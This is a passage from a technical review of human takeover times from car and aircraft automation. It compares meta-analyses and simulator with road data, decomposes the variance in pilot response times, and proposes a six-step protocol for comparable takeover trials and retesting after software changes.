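Researchers have studied takeovers from automation far more often with car drivers than with pilots, so the driving studies are a good test of whether response times reproduce. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. Mean takeover times across 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

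Much of this range has an explanation. The slowest drivers were responding to a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. In a study near the fast end, drivers had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which removes many other differences:

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
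|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A request to take over instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Surrounding traffic instead of none (few studies) | +0.49 s |

The time budget is how long drivers have before the car reaches its limit or hits something. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with more time use it to check their mirrors and settle into position. If so, drivers with long takeover times may have chosen to take longer, and might have acted faster in an emergency. Part of the link between longer budgets and longer takeover times could also be an artefact, because the averages exclude drivers who never responded before a collision, so a short budget leaves only the faster drivers.

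*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* (Sekadakis and Yannis, 2025), a newer meta-analysis of 51 studies, reproduces some of these results and contradicts others. It too found shorter takeover times with an alert and longer times with a larger time budget. But it associated urgent takeover requests with times about 37% longer, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' model the most urgent situations shorten times by about 37%. The two analyses also differ on whether other traffic slows drivers down or speeds them up.

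Zhang and colleagues may have measured different things from Sekadakis and Yannis under similar names. Zhang and colleagues graded urgency mainly by the time left before a collision, and recorded whether the driver had to take other road users into account. Sekadakis and Yannis compared levels of traffic volume and refer to the urgency of the request. An urgently worded request and an imminent crash could affect drivers differently. In one experiment, drivers in the same age group and with the same secondary task were slower in heavy traffic than in light traffic, which supports Zhang and colleagues. Young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, according to figures reproduced in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025).

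Sekadakis and Yannis also found that faster takeovers were associated with harder braking and steering, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. Two laboratories could therefore measure the same takeover time even if their drivers differed in how safely they took over.

### Simulator against road

Liang and colleagues compared the simulator averages with 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across manufacturers. The overall mean was 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' mostly simulator-based studies.

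This seems to contradict Cardosi and colleagues' advice to treat simulator results as a best case, but the drivers were probably in very different situations. The manufacturers' drivers were likely testing prototypes and watching for trouble, while participants in 377 of Zhang and colleagues' 520 conditions had another task to do when they had to take over. Zhang and colleagues add that drivers may feel less at risk in a simulator and so have less reason to hurry. In NASA's flights with the Tigershark drone, by contrast, pilots responded more slowly than in the simulator, apparently because they took more care to get a controller's approval. No single correction factor could convert simulator times to real ones in all these cases.

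Research on simulator quality is also inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of fidelity, but they grouped real cars with moving-platform simulators, and only five of their studies used real cars. In *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, Soares, Lobo and colleagues linked low-fidelity simulators and simpler experiments to shorter takeover times and fewer crashes.

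Laboratory tests can also give drivers more warning than cars on sale do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests of two cars that issued a takeover request only about half a second before drifting out of their lanes. Typical experiments give drivers three to seven seconds, so a driver who succeeded in every one of them could still fail in either car. The paper also treats the 2.72-second average as the minimum time a driver needs for a safe takeover, but many drivers need longer than the average.

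### When the clock starts and stops

Simulator studies usually measure response time from the moment the car asks the driver to take over, but on real roads drivers often act before any request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. They excluded takeovers in which the driver simply wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off, so a tester who measured from the switch-off would record a negative response time in those cases.

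Results depend just as much on when the measurement ends. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the car came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. For drivers who braked, the most dangerous moment came on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, so a tester who stopped recording when the driver took control would have missed it.

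The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has tried to give researchers common terms in its two-part technical report, *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020). The first part defines the stages of a takeover and the intervals between them. It separates takeovers that the car requests from those that the driver begins, much like the distinction here between handovers and silent failures. The second part lists what researchers should control or vary so that others can compare their results, including the driver's experience, trust, posture and drowsiness, the system's reliability and time budget, the test scenario, the performance measures, and the choice of simulator or road.

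Researchers do not have to follow these documents, and the first part describes itself as informative. Researchers who use the same term can also measure it differently. According to Liang and colleagues, ISO defines takeover time as ending at "the start of manual driving". Some researchers stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others wait for a deliberate input, usually a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. A driver who grips the wheel after one second and steers after three would have a takeover time of one second by the first measure and three by the second.

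### Splitting the variation into its sources

Testers can estimate how far a result might shift elsewhere by dividing the variation in response times among its sources. In the approach example, pilots have a median response time of 6 seconds and a log spread of 0.5. The square of the log spread is the log variance, 0.25, which is useful because variances from independent sources add up. Suppose a large research programme divided it as follows:

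| Source | Log variance |
|---|---|
| Pilots | 0.10 |
| Scenarios | 0.08 |
| Aircraft | 0.05 |
| Residual, such as one pilot's variation from day to day | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.25 |

Suppose a laboratory tests hundreds of pilots in one scenario on one aircraft and gets a median of 6 seconds. Testing that many pilots averages out the differences between them, but not the differences between scenarios and aircraft, because the laboratory tried only one of each. The variances for scenarios and aircraft add up to 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13, which gives a log spread of √0.13 = 0.36, or a factor of e^0.36 = 1.43. The typical median across all scenarios and aircraft could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 6 ÷ 1.43 = 4.2 seconds to 6 × 1.43 = 8.6 seconds. This range covers one standard deviation each way, so the true value would fall outside it about a third of the time.

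The range is wider still for a specific new scenario on a specific new aircraft, because both the original combination and the new one may have been unusually fast or slow. The unresolved variance doubles to 0.26, and the plausible range becomes 3.6 to 10.0 seconds.

A narrow trial also makes late responses look rarer than they are. Within one scenario on one aircraft, only the pilot and residual variances remain. They total 0.12, so 0.7% of pilots would miss the 14-second deadline. With the same median and deadline, 4.5% would miss it across all scenarios and aircraft. Within one scenario on an aircraft with a median of 8.6 seconds, 8% would miss it.

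Testing more pilots does almost nothing to fix this, but spreading them across scenarios and aircraft helps:

| Trial | Plausible range for the overall median |
|---|---|
| 40 pilots, one scenario, one aircraft | 4.2 to 8.6 s |
| 400 pilots, one scenario, one aircraft | 4.2 to 8.6 s |
| 40 pilots, eight scenarios, one aircraft | 4.7 to 7.7 s |
| 40 pilots, four scenarios, two aircraft | 4.8 to 7.5 s |

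These ranges assume that a scenario affects pilots equally on every aircraft. They would be wider if the effect differed between aircraft. For example, a gust that hides a wrong descent in an eVTOL might be barely noticeable in an airliner.

Estimating the variances takes a more elaborate trial. If each pilot meets only one failure, testers can't tell whether a slow response is typical of that pilot, so they learn only that the variance between pilots and the variance within each pilot add up to 0.12. Giving each pilot several failures separates the two, although pilots expect trouble after the first one. Testers also need more than two aircraft, because two that happened to be alike would make the variance between aircraft look close to zero.

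The car studies suggest that an unresolved variance of 0.13 is realistic. After allowing for urgency, alerts, handheld devices and several other conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a remaining log variance of 0.136 between studies and 0.038 within them, so differences between studies made up 78% of the unexplained variation. Their model predicts a mean of 2.15 seconds for the most common conditions, but a study could easily get a mean of 1.5 or 3.1 seconds. These figures describe averages and leave out differences between individual drivers, so they correspond to the 0.13 in the approach example, not the full 0.25.

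### Who should decide how many flights are enough

In the United States, Flight Standardization Boards judge how much training pilots need when they move to a new or modified aircraft. The FAA forms a board when a manufacturer asks for one. In a procedure called a T test, the board compares the new aircraft with an existing one that the manufacturer chooses. The board may consider the combined effect of all the versions a pilot might fly, but doesn't have to.

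Cardosi and colleagues interviewed six people who had chaired these boards and four human factors specialists. Procedures varied from one chairperson to another, and manufacturers who relied on their experience with an earlier board sometimes misjudged what the next one would want. Boards usually test only two or three crews in addition to FAA pilots. If a problem affects one crew in five, a test with three crews will miss it about half the time. If one crew does fail, the cause may be one pilot, the way the two pilots worked together or poor training. The guidance doesn't specify when the crew may try again.

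The Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which advises the FAA, wants the agency to set the parameters, criteria and number of flights a board uses to assess whether an aircraft is suitable for its intended operations. Fixed rules would let manufacturers plan and make it easier to compare findings between boards. They would also stop a board from adding flights until it got the result it expected.

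Cardosi and colleagues say that specifying the number of flights would be counterproductive, and report that the chairpersons they interviewed would not support it either. A new flight control system needs more testing than a small change to a display, so a standard number would be wasteful for the display or inadequate for the control system. One chairperson wanted clearer pass and fail criteria but thought a single "redline" limit on performance would be inappropriate. Cardosi and colleagues agree, partly because there is so little objective data on complex pilot performance to support such a limit.

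The chairpersons' objection to a universal number is sound, although they have an interest in keeping their discretion and ten interviews are a small sample. The objection is much weaker against a number chosen separately for each project. After studying the new aircraft, a chairperson could decide to test 12 crews in four scenarios, write down what counts as a failure and when a crew may repeat a run, and only then start the flights. If something unexpected came up, the board could add flights and report them separately. Experts would still decide what to test, but the results could not influence the rules. Cardosi and colleagues also want boards to set formal rules for excluding outliers.

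### Retesting after a software change

A software update can invalidate a trial even if the cockpit looks the same. For example, an update that makes the autopilot enter a wrong descent more gently would give the pilot a weaker cue. Cardosi and colleagues point out that functions added to a display after certification can also make a pilot go through more steps to reach the original information.

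In its 2023 report on the 737 MAX, GAMA advises against retesting only the part that changed, because a change can have unforeseen effects on parts that stayed the same. It recommends checking the assumed crew response for each system, both alone and in combination with others. Doing this after every update would be expensive, so GAMA would match the effort to the risk, as the guidance on section 25.1302 does.

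Retesting only the hardest scenario also reduces the amount of testing, but it can miss failures in easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight open autopilots for cars. For most of them, passing a hard test did not guarantee passing an easier one. Completing a manoeuvre also did not guarantee that the autopilot could complete it from a point partway through. Aircraft autopilots may be more predictable, but manufacturers should check that before they drop the easier scenarios.

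Inconsistent automation also makes it harder to compare people. If the same command produces a sharp descent for one pilot and a gentle one for the next, some of the difference in their response times comes from the automation. Testers can avoid this by recording one failure and replaying it identically until the pilot acts. Once the pilot acts, the aircraft has to respond, so testers should log its path on every run.

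### A protocol for comparable trials

For the wrong descent on approach, a protocol could have six steps:

1. Fix the definitions and at least one reference scenario. The clock starts when the autopilot begins the wrong descent, and stops when the pilot has disconnected it and pulled the control back past a set threshold. Every laboratory flies the same descent from 600 ft in smooth air, with the same duties for the pilot, and calculates the deadline for its own aircraft.
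2. Vary the conditions that will differ in service. Testers can add a gust, darkness, a radio call and a descent that begins at a different height. They recruit several crews from each of several airlines. If they want to apply the result to more than one control scheme, they test more than one.
3. Register the plan before the first flight, in a dated document that the testers can't alter later. It gives the number of crews, the main measure, the pass mark, and the rules for excluding a run or repeating it. It also predicts how results from the new aircraft should compare with earlier ones, so that an unexpected difference is easy to recognise.
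4. Report enough for someone else to repeat the trial. This includes the pilots' experience and recent training, what the testers told them, the simulator, the software version, and the control mode at failure onset. The mode matters because, as Feary and colleagues note, engaging an autopilot changes how the pilot commands the aircraft. The results cover every pilot, including those who never responded, and list needless interventions and outcomes as well as times.
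5. Share the result of each run, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, because averages hide the slowest responses. Manufacturers may refuse to publish data that could help a competitor or identify a pilot. They could instead remove the names and give the data to a regulator or research centre that publishes combined results. Cardosi and colleagues suggest doing something similar with safety data that US airlines already share with the FAA, though they warn that the cost could be prohibitive and that existing agreements restrict its use.
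6. Retest when a change affects what the pilot sees, what the controls do or how the automation fails. Testers recruit pilots who haven't met the failure, and assign them at random to the old or new software. They fly the reference scenario first, then the scenarios most likely to reveal a problem with the change. If the old version no longer gives its original results, something else about the trial has changed, and the testers have to find it before they blame the update.
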